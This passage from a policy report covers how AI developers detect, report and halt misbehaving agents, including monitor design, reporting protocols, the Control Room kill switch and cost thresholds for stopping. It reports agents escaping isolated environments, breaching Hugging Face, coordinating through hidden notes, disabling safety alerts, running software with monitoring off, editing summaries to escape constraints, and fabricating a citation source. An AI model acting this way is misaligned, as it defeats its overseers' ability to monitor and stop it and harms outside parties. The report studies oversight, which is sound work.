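| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 168 hours |
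| Monitor and review | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 3 hours |
| More sensitive monitor and review | 8.9 | 100 | 1.1 | 18 hours |

The last design misses about as many cases as the monitor alone but takes roughly a ninth of the staff time. This is presumably why OpenAI accepts false alarms from its probes. However, the review has to process about ten times as many sessions, and every stage takes time.

The example assumes that the review judges every kind of case equally well. If both stages rely on similar models reading the same text, they may make the same mistakes, and the cases they miss would then be mostly of one kind. That would be much worse than missing a random tenth, because a developer could miss the same behaviour every day. Checking network logs as well as transcripts makes this less likely.

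A large incident is easier to catch than these figures suggest. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and if a monitor is running, it needs to catch only one of them to start an investigation.

### Which sessions anyone monitors

In March 2026, LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* described how OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents, including their reasoning. IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups.

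But this figure covers only coding traffic. July's intrusion began in cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running, so the missing 0.1% did not contribute to it. The priority was understandable, since coding agents worked with the company's real code while research agents were supposedly sealed off. In effect, OpenAI monitored the coding agents and relied on isolation for the research agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now concludes that the company should not depend on isolation alone.

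In August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the reasoning in all work where a model has tools. By the end of October, it was monitoring all internal use of Codex and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It was also monitoring most workloads for other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By November 18, it reported monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

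A rule based on capability has a weak point with new research models, because it can't be applied until someone has judged how capable the model is. Monitoring every new model fully until then would be safer.

Agents can also create gaps in monitoring that the developer has already set up. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team, apparently because its instructions prohibited messages on the workplace chat app. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company doesn't know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid monitoring. The answer matters less for detection than for training, because in either case a developer needs an independent list of what is running to spot unmonitored agents.

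OpenAI uses a reduced version of its internal monitoring for some customers of its most capable models. Flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what happened, and a business can send alerts to its own security team. The first person to recognise a problem may therefore not work for the developer, as with Anthropic's arrangement for customers who keep their own logs.

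Other developers' monitoring is hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, reviewed eight companies in November 2025 and found no public plan for controlling misaligned models internally at seven of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind had an early sketch without technical details. A company may still monitor its models without a public plan, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview a few months later, but without one outsiders couldn't tell which activities each company was leaving unwatched.

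### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the July intrusion

In August, OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it offered no test of this. In October, it reported replaying the agents' recorded behaviour through the new system. In the replay, the alert came around 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

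No independent check of the replay has been published. OpenAI had also studied the replayed incident for months while improving the monitors, so they may have done better on it than they would on an unfamiliar one. Replaying an incident that the builders had never seen would provide much better evidence.

OpenAI believes that the warning would have given responders time to act "well before our models were able to access external services". This is hard to reconcile with its own August timeline, in which the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on July 11. A warning thirty hours earlier would have come on the night of July 9, when one agent broke out of its test machine and reached the internet. By then, other agents had been online for almost two days, and about 14 hours earlier they had run code in someone else's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI may be counting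 escapes and breaches differently in the two accounts. On the most natural reading, though, the warning would have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late to prevent all outside access.

A live case from September is more convincing. During a training run, a model got onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. NDTV Profit reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is almost certainly the training-run incident of September 20, because OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on October 1. Fifteen minutes is far shorter than the weeks or months that developers needed in most of the other cases. But this is a single success, and the rule was easy to check because an agent in a sealed environment should never reach the internet. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police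 did not break such a clear rule.

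## Rules for reporting worrying behaviour inside a company

An alert or an employee's observation helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 had a way to report it, at least formally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that month, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which the company may learn of an incident from an employee, an automated monitor, a user, a regulator or the press. But the public description doesn't specify which behaviour an employee should report, so someone who sees an agent do something odd but harmless could reasonably conclude that the plan doesn't apply.

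A reporting protocol is a set of written rules for handling worrying behaviour, from when someone notices it until the company closes the case. In August, OpenAI announced a protocol for misaligned behaviour as an addition to its existing plan. The table lists what any such protocol has to settle, and how much of this OpenAI had settled in its August technical report and the disclosure rules it published in September.

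| Element | What the protocol has to settle | In force at OpenAI | Promised by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable behaviour | Which conduct people must report even if it has done no harm | A broad definition of misalignment | A list of triggers, with three examples so far |
| Who may report | Whether monitors, staff, contractors and outside testers can all open a case | Monitors, any employee, users and outsiders | – |
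| Severity | How serious the case is, and what response follows | General severity ratings | Levels specific to misaligned behaviour |
| Time limits | How soon someone must look, decide and notify | A page at any hour for the most severe alerts | Automatic shutdown of an evaluation if nobody answers |
| Investigation | Who owns the case | Response teams | A clearer list of the teams that must take part |
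| Decision rights | Who may pause, isolate, notify and restart | Paged responders may end an experiment | The remaining assignments |
| Notice to affected parties | Who warns them, and by when | Case by case | A named decision-maker, but no deadline |
| Records and lessons | What the company keeps, and who learns from it | A review "if needed", and public reports on selected cases | Further improvements |

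OpenAI lists the protocol under the heading "Changes made", but describes most of it in the future tense. In August, only the parts tied to monitoring were working, including the rule that teams should pause an activity if they cannot quickly show that an alarm is false. The parts that failed in May and June were not yet in place. These depend on human judgement, such as how serious a strange observation is and who decides what to do about it.

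### Behaviour that counts before any harm

OpenAI's three example triggers are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting around another organisation's security controls. The first includes failed attempts, which is important because a company that waits for a successful one loses time. On May 8, an agent that needed some online files tried to make OpenAI's package server fetch them from the internet. The attempt failed and damaged nothing, but it came four days before the first message on the board and 64 days before the first leak from Hugging Face.

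It is harder to write a rule for when to report coordination between agents. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a dedicated tool, so messages between agents are often intended. Even a note in the wrong place can have an innocent explanation. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that agents had often first written notes to shared systems as memory, or to test how a system worked. Other agents then found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. An employee who finds such a note can't easily tell whether other agents have already made that inference. A good rule would therefore require a report whenever an agent bypasses the provided tool and writes something that agents in another run can read. The agent's motive can be considered later.

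IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies define in advance when unauthorised access, network scanning, use of credentials, a lasting foothold or an attempt to bypass controls becomes an incident, and what staff should do next. That list would have covered the scanning in June but probably not the notes in May, because the agents wrote them with credentials OpenAI had given them and didn't need to exploit a flaw.

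It would also miss some kinds of deception. In one of the cases OpenAI made public in September, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue long tasks, so that it could disregard its normal constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports 27 such edits. A firewall would not detect them, but an employee reading the summaries might.

OpenAI's September rules avoid the problem by defining misalignment as any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. This definition is sensible for voluntary reports but too broad for mandatory ones, since it also covers a model that writes 300 words when the user wanted 200. A company probably needs a short list of behaviours that employees must report and an open invitation to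 report anything else.

### Who investigates and who decides

Carlucci and colleagues had found gaps in decision rights in June, before the intrusion. They used current law and public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe how a typical developer handles incidents. Employees report through an internal chat platform or an anonymous channel. Monitors pass their cases to a small group of human reviewers, who can escalate them. Both routes lead to an incident-response team, which decides how thoroughly to investigate. The team can reverse what the agent did, patch security or monitoring, change the training, hand the case to researchers or tell the public.

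The documents also mention a power to pause or restrict a model if the company loses confidence in it, but Carlucci and colleagues could not find who holds that power or who has to report incidents to the regulator. Yet the documents do name an executive who may allow temporary internal deployment before an audit is complete. The companies may well have assigned the other two roles privately, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge.

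OpenAI's account of June suggests that the company may have had this gap. It records that on-call staff "advised" that the run did not need to be stopped, but doesn't mention who would have had to order a stop. The August protocol is supposed to settle this. It will cover decisions to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify affected parties and approve a return to normal.

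Assigning these rights to senior people creates its own risk. Carlucci and colleagues describe a failure called procedural delay, in which the right person sees that a model must be stopped but approval takes so long that stopping it no longer helps. An on-call engineer should be able to pause a run without asking anyone, but it makes sense to require more signatures to continue it.

Among the other developers, Anthropic has published the most. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer, board oversight, an anonymous channel for reports that the company is breaking its own rules, and a less formal practice of reporting model incidents on Slack. It has also admitted that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. Carlucci and colleagues had only Google DeepMind's general safety framework to work from. Outsiders cannot yet compare how well these procedures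 work.

### Telling the people affected, and the public

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced rules for deciding which cases to make public. Any employee may flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It set no fixed time for larger investigations.

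According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), this last track is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, and the Hugging Face incident would have gone on it. Cases with an outside victim are therefore the most likely to have no deadline. Having no deadline is defensible for publication, because a public account of an unrepaired flaw could help other attackers. But it would be a poor rule for warning the victim, as OpenAI's long silence over the Medicare portal showed. A protocol should set a separate, much shorter deadline for warning the victim privately, and allow the warning to be incomplete.

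Even so, the new rules are an improvement. OpenAI acknowledged that it had often held back individual cases until it could publish several together. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the incidents to October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. In that test, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to a hosting site and then cited it.

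### Behaviour that belongs to nobody

OpenAI had one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. The message board might not have come under either plan. A security team looks for intruders and broken controls, but the agents had used valid credentials. An alignment team studies why models behave as they do, and might have treated the board as an interesting finding to write up later. OpenAI now concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit neatly into either category.

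In September it became public that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found the posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident is not clearly either. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If that is right, news of the incident had reached senior enough people, but they had no rule for what to do with it.

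Renaming the categories won't help much, because agents will presumably do new things that fall between them. It would be more useful to have one person from each team assess every report together. Either could escalate a case, but both would have to agree to close it. The teams also need a single register of past cases. If the May sighting had been in one, the responders who found the board in June could have searched for "message board" and learned that it was at least a month old.

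### One alert from first report to closure

A hypothetical company rates incidents on four levels. At Level 1, an agent behaves oddly within a single run. At Level 2, the behaviour crosses between runs or internal systems. At Level 3, the agent has gained administrator rights or reached something outside the company. At Level 4, staff cannot stop it by ordinary means.

An engineer reading a transcript sees that an agent in a training run has saved a file to a shared software store. The file's name is a request for a missing price table. The agent was allowed to write there, and nothing is broken. She fills in a short form with the run number and a sentence about what she saw. She doesn't have to explain the behaviour or ask her manager first. Submitting the form preserves the transcript and the contents of the store, so routine clean-up can't delete them.

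By 10:50, two duty officers, one from security and one from alignment, have read the report. The mandatory list includes communication between runs outside the provided tools, so they cannot dismiss the note. They search the register and find nothing similar. They rate the case Level 2, and at 11:05 they pause the three runs that use the store and block new files. They have the authority to take both steps themselves. They then appoint an investigator who doesn't work on any of the three projects.

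By 16:00, the investigator has found 14 notes by nine agents. Most are requests for files, but one explains how to make the store fetch pages from the internet. The day before, an agent used this method to log in to a file-hosting site with a password that a stranger had accidentally posted online. The investigator raises the case to Level 3, which brings in the head of security, an executive, and a lawyer who checks whether the law requires a report and how soon.

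Level 3 also starts a 24-hour deadline for warning anyone affected. At 9:00 on Wednesday, the company writes to the hosting site and the account's owner. It tells them which account the agent used, when the agent used it, and which files it opened, and adds that it doesn't yet know why the agent did this. An employee then phones the site to make sure someone has read the message.

Over the following week, engineers close the route to the internet. The alignment team checks whether agents that used the notes earned higher rewards in training, and finds that several did. The company therefore returns to a version of the model saved before the first note. Someone with no stake in the project's schedule approves the restart.

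The case closes on the twelfth day. By then, staff have staged the same behaviour and confirmed that a monitor catches it, and every team with a similar store has heard about the problem. The register contains a full entry, including the original Level 2 rating and the reason it changed. The engineer hears what her report led to. The decision on whether to publish follows separately.

The company lost about a week of work on three training runs. If the notes had been harmless, it would have lost about an afternoon. The most important moment was probably the first half-hour, when the only evidence was a file name and the duty officers had good reason to move on to other work. They followed the list instead of having to decide for themselves. But no list would have helped if the engineer had never opened the transcript.

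### Over-reporting and alarm fatigue

A company that encourages people to report anything odd will receive many reports that lead nowhere. When the reports come from staff, a frontier developer can easily afford to assess them. If 1,000 employees each submitted one report a month and each report took 20 minutes to assess, the work would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs.

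Automated monitors produce many more cases. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months of monitoring its coding agents, or six to seven a day. A team can handle that many, but they are frequent enough for escalation to become routine. Anthropic staff reviewed about 30 summaries a week.

The more serious danger is that fatigue leads a company to change its rules. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, exceptions to permissions accumulate, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken oversight. After a few months, several supposedly independent safeguards may let the same problem through. Carlucci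 and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not check whether this is happening anywhere.

A rule that has never caught anything may be useless, or it may guard against something rare. Before deleting it, a company could stage the behaviour the rule is meant to catch and see whether anything else detects it. The company could also keep the threshold for reporting low but page staff only for a few severe triggers, since people tire of being woken much sooner than of reading a queue of reports.

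### Protecting employees who report

An employee who reports worrying behaviour may be asking the company to stop a colleague's experiment, or their own team's, shortly before a deadline. Whistleblower laws matter if the company retaliates, but most reports never get that far. Employees are more likely to be discouraged by an irritated manager or the suspicion that nobody reads the reports.

Employees need a way to report without going through their manager, and a rule that nobody will hold an honest false alarm against them. They also need to learn what happened to their report, because someone who never hears back will probably report less in future. Carlucci and colleagues found no channel for such feedback in the documents they examined.

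Anonymity protects people, but it makes an investigation harder if nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions. An anonymous two-way messaging channel would solve most of this problem. Many employees would presumably be willing to give their names anyway when reporting a model rather than an executive.

OpenAI's September rules let any employee flag a case and request its publication, but technical staff make the decision. That is reasonable, because most employees can't judge what is safe to disclose. But an employee who thinks the decision is wrong should be able to appeal to someone outside the team that made it. OpenAI already has a board-level Safety and Security Committee that could hear these appeals. Contractors and outside testers such as Irregular should have the same rights.

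### Why companies have no common threshold

Even a company with a good protocol has to decide for itself when a case becomes an emergency. In 2025, Somani and colleagues at the research organisation RAND noted a lack of clear emergency thresholds. More broadly, the safety frameworks companies had published did not take a consistent approach to escalating risks.

They trace the problem to more basic questions that developers and governments had not settled: which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards affect those capabilities and which warning signs are the most reliable. Without those answers, it is hard to agree how many warning signs are too many. One company might treat an agent's use of stolen credentials as an emergency and phone the government, while another opens a routine ticket. An official who receives the call can't tell whether the company has an unusually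 serious problem or is just more cautious than others.

The risk tiers in OpenAI's governance framework don't fill this gap, because they describe a model's capabilities rather than its recent actions. A Tier 2 model, for example, can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. The agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing, so they were not reliably evading detection, but they still broke into another company. Tiers are useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, but they give little help to an engineer deciding whether to wake an executive at night. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

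The October practices from the US agencies have since provided common definitions of a control incident and a near-miss, although companies don't have to use them. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria for disclosure with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

The same act can be trivial in one company and dangerous in another, depending on what the agent has access to, which is one objection to a common threshold. Companies could still agree on what triggers a phone call without agreeing on everything that follows. "An agent has used someone else's credentials outside the company" would be a good first trigger, because people can apply it without knowing what the agent wanted.

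### Reporting between companies

A company that discovers a new kind of misbehaviour may be able to warn others before their agents misbehave in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that such warnings need different rules from formal reports. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse.

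Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings that could help prevent future incidents. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it is usually one-way. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an event and recovering from it. In the invented case above, pausing the runs was incident response. The lawyer was checking whether the company had to make an incident report. Telling other developers that agents can use a software store as a message board would be information sharing, and the company could do it even if no law required a report.

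In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. The companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples that an outsider could check.

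The summer's events give some reason to doubt the agreement. It was 16 months old when OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for break-ins. But OpenAI could hardly have shared the significance of a message board that its own incident leaders didn't know about. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers such a finding, because a habit of leaving notes for other agents is a tendency, which isn't quite a vulnerability, a threat or a capability. Hugging Face and Irregular, which had information that developers needed, are not among the six companies.

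The Forum thinks that sharing near-misses and early warnings should generally be voluntary. It worries that broad reporting duties would overwhelm regulators with minor cases, and that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the argument about volume is still a good one.

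The argument about sharing is only partly right. If a company's duty to report depends on what happened, telling a competitor about it should neither create nor remove that duty. If sharing removed the duty, a company could describe a serious incident as an early warning, share it with five competitors and never tell a regulator.

The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, because a hurried report may get the cause wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its break-ins partly did. Companies could instead report the facts they have first and explain the cause in a later report.

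## Internal circuit-breakers and the decision to restart

Someone who hears of worrying behaviour and has the authority to act still needs a quick way to stop the system. In July, OpenAI's responders took hours to begin stopping runs on the company's own machines. With an internal circuit-breaker, the developer has already made the hard choices about stopping, at a time when nobody was tired or behind schedule. The decision to restart can be harder, because by then the pause is costing money and the danger seems to have passed.

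### The parts of a circuit-breaker

OpenAI announced a working example of an internal circuit-breaker on November 9, according to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un „buton de oprire de urgență” pentru inteligența artificială*. Called Control Room, it is a central service that decides whether each research job may keep using a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how it works. Researchers must register each job and receive an identifier for it. The job sends this identifier with each request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised, and refuses the request if someone has ordered a stop. Because there are so many requests, engines reuse Control Room's recent answers for a short time, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds to work.

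A circuit-breaker has six parts, and Control Room has some version of each.

| Part | What the developer has to settle | Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets it off | A stop order |
| Action | What it does | Engines give the job no further model output |
| Scope | How much it stops | Everything under the same job identifier, across all models and engines |
| Authority | Who may set it off | Researchers, and a model that monitors the job |
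| Fail-safe default | What happens if the breaker itself fails | Engines refuse all requests until the service recovers |
| Restart condition | What must be true before work resumes | A job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case to run at all |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions.

The best feature of this design is that a stop doesn't depend on the job's own shutdown code. The job may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with that code. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in September's escape, which is a good reason to put the switch where an agent can't reach it.

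Cutting off the model doesn't undo what it has already done, though. If an agent has started a program that copies files, the program may keep running after the agent is cut off. Control Room also can't stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers. Inside the company, OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

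The fail-safe default would halt research for almost nine hours a year even if the service worked 99.9% of the time. Gruetzemacher considers such a default essential, and he is right, because otherwise an agent could defeat the breaker by crashing it. The Insider reports that the default already covered frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Engineers who lose an afternoon to an outage may ask for a way to bypass the default, but the company should refuse because agents would look for the same bypass.

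OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but most of the delay comes from alerting staff and waiting for them to decide. If an alert takes 15 minutes to reach staff and they take 30 minutes to decide what to do, the 35 seconds are just over 1% of the total. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 163 actions an hour. At that pace, they would take one or two actions in 35 seconds and more than 120 in the 45 minutes before staff reached a decision. A monitoring model's ability to trigger a stop without waiting for staff therefore matters more than eliminating the 35 seconds. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

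### Other kinds of stop

An executive's decision to halt training during an incident is a pause but not a circuit-breaker, because nobody set the condition for halting in advance. An executive can consider facts that no rule anticipated, but can also find reasons to delay the halt.

Escalatory measures are also deliberate decisions, but they belong to a planned series. Gruetzemacher borrows the idea from escalation ladders in nuclear strategy, which run from mild responses to extreme ones. Nuclear powers escalate partly to signal resolve, whereas Gruetzemacher mainly wants to keep the response proportionate and require higher authority for each step. A developer might isolate one system, then disconnect its network, then shut down the data centre. Engineers design circuit-breakers to be much easier to reset than these measures are to reverse.

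A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, even if it has caused no harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

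In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the pause did not depend on misconduct by the model.

"Circuit breakers" is also the name of a training method that Zou and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They trained models to divert the internal patterns that lead to harmful output, so that a harmful answer breaks down partway through. Staff can't use this method to halt a run.

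Well before this year's incidents, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a range of responses for a released model that turns out to be dangerous, from restricting certain users or capabilities to withdrawing the model. It urged developers to keep control over access to their models and to establish with business customers in advance that such corrections might happen. The framework covers models that customers already use, but most of the stops in 2026 were in research, where a developer has no customers to consult.

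### Lessons from stock markets and reactors

Gruetzemacher compares circuit-breakers to trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. US exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. These halts work partly because everyone can see the index and partly because a pause gives frightened investors time to think. An AI developer has no single number that measures misbehaviour, and a 15-minute pause probably won't change an agent's goals.

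Trading halts can also backfire when people know the threshold. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, and investors seem to have rushed to sell before it could stop them. Regulators suspended the rule within days. An agent that knows what sets off a monitor could similarly stay just below the limit or hurry to finish before triggering it. The agents in July had researched how their benchmark's scorer worked, so this is plausible. Developers should probably keep the exact triggers out of anything their models can read.

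Nuclear reactors are a better comparison. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power failure makes the rods drop and ends the chain reaction. Control Room follows the same principle when it breaks down, by refusing requests. Reactor operators also have to find out what caused a shutdown before they restart, so they don't restart on a timer.

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after a successful shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three cores melted because the tsunami disabled the cooling. Similarly, a stopped AI agent can leave behind accounts, stolen credentials and running programs. About seven hours after OpenAI's responders began stopping runs in July, they deleted an administrator account that an agent had created.

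Both analogies are imperfect because exchanges and power plants have decades of data on normal operation, while developers have been running agents this capable for only a few months. Developers' first thresholds will often be wrong. Unlike a reactor, an agent can also look for a way to keep running.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher isn't entirely consistent about what circuit-breakers are for. His framework reserves them mainly for accidental incidents, but he also recommends internal circuit-breakers to developers as part of the earliest line of defence, right after arguing that only developers are likely to keep adversarial incidents small.

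His own lists of measures for adversarial incidents and for accidents overlap. Isolating the system is one of his measures against a minor adversarial incident. For accidents, he suggests automatic kill switches, sandboxes, limits on how fast a system may make decisions, and points where a person must approve the next step. An engineer on call would see little difference between isolating a system and tripping its kill switch.

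He also accepts that circuit-breakers with extreme thresholds might help against either type if an AI system had damaged people's ability to respond. But he thinks they are generally a poor way to shut down critical infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm would do so much harm. He concedes that the distinction is underdeveloped.

The inconsistency mostly disappears if the developer treats the stop and the reset separately. A fast automatic stop is useful against both types of incident. An automatic reset suits two systems stuck in a loop, but it would let an adversary try again. The developer should therefore let software stop the system and require people to restart it. The automatic stop then becomes the lowest step of the escalation ladder.

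Requiring someone to approve a restart means that harmless accidents take longer to fix. A research run that waits until morning for approval loses a night's work, which a developer can tolerate. A hospital that relies on a model to schedule operations may not be able to wait, so the requirement would be too strict for some products.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI's August rule for severe alerts reverses the usual burden of proof, since work otherwise tends to continue while people are unsure. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They may end the experiment immediately. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

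On July 19, the alert came at 12:03. If the rule had applied and someone had answered at once, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read 956 passwords and keys. But the alert came from an ordinary security tool and reported unusual account activity, so staff might not have rated it as severe. In that case, the 30 minutes would never have started.

An alert should also count as false only if the behaviour did not happen. Being able to explain the behaviour is not enough. The responders in June had traced the network scanning to a benchmark, and a team that wants to finish its test could easily treat such an explanation as grounds to carry on.

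The rule also depends on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI was building a system to terminate evaluations automatically if staff don't respond within a short time. It was also developing tools to stop, in one step, every job of a given type or every job that uses a given kind of agent. Its long-term goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The automatic stop for unanswered pages is probably the most valuable of these, because it protects against ordinary failures such as a phone left on silent.

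### When a stop is worth its cost

A developer can estimate how sure it needs to be before stopping a system. Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to serious harm, *L* the loss if that happens, *e* the chance that stopping now would prevent the harm, and *C* the cost of stopping.

- The expected cost of continuing is p × L.
- The expected cost of stopping is C + p × (1 − e) × L, because the harm may happen anyway.

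Stopping is cheaper if C + p × (1 − e) × L is less than p × L. This simplifies to:

**p × e × L > C**

Suppose that stopping costs $1 million, the loss would be $200 million, and stopping has an 80% chance of preventing it. The developer should then stop if *p* exceeds 1 ÷ (0.8 × 200) = 0.625%, or one in 160. This means stopping even when it is 99% sure that nothing serious will happen, rather than waiting until harm seems likely.

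Developers need cheaper options than shutting down a whole run for every alert. In the earlier example of a monitor with a low false-alarm rate, only one alert in 112 was real, but that is still above the threshold. If each real alert meant a $200 million loss, the developer would have to pay for about a thousand $1 million stops a day. This table gives some examples of cheaper options, using invented costs and the same $200 million loss.

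| Action | Cost | Chance of preventing the harm | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze one session | $1,000 | 30% | 0.0017% |
| Stop the whole run | $1 million | 80% | 0.625% |
| Stop all frontier training for two weeks | $100 million | 95% | 53% |

A developer with several options should compare the added benefit of each step with its added cost. Stopping the run instead of only freezing the session raises the chance of preventing the loss by 50 percentage points and costs $999,000 more, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above about 1%. Stopping all training raises the chance by another 15 points and costs a further $99 million. This last step is never worthwhile here, because it reduces the expected loss by at most $30 million (15% of $200 million). If the loss could reach $10 billion, stopping all training would be worthwhile if *p* were above 6.6%.

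The same method applies to the 30-minute rule. Suppose that half an hour of investigation clears nine out of ten false alarms, but that the delay reduces the chance of preventing harm from 80% to 70%. If any stop costs $1 million, the developer should stop before investigating only when *p* is above about 4%. If a half-hour pause costs $20,000 because the run can easily resume, that threshold drops to about 0.09%. Letting an activity continue while staff investigate therefore makes sense mainly when interrupting it is expensive. For many research runs, pausing first would probably be better.

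The calculation uses the full $200 million loss, but the developer might bear only part of it. If it would bear only a tenth, its own threshold rises from 0.625% to 6.25%, and it will carry on in many cases where society would want it to stop. A company could correct for this by using the full loss in its calculations, but its managers would have to act against its financial interest.

It also treats *p* as a known number, but responders can do little more than guess it, and their guess may depend on how much they want the run to finish. This is the best argument for fixed triggers, which don't require anyone to estimate a probability during an incident.

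Small risks also add up. A developer that accepts a 0.5% risk of a serious incident on each of 200 separate runs has a 63% chance of at least one. That may be tolerable if the harm is only financial and the company can repay it. The formula gives no useful answer for a loss that nobody could recover from. It would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid such a loss, so a developer that followed it literally would never run anything.

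### The stops of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted work several times in 2026. Every stop in the table was the developer's own decision, and managers made most of these decisions after an incident or a worrying test result.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Varied; many jobs were still on hold on August 18 | Each job had to meet new security controls |
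| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Escape on September 20 | 11 days | Repairs, attacks by test agents, and no live internet |
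| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's own break-ins | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next flagship model | No incident; the company wanted stronger safeguards | At least six weeks, from November | Enough progress on security by January |

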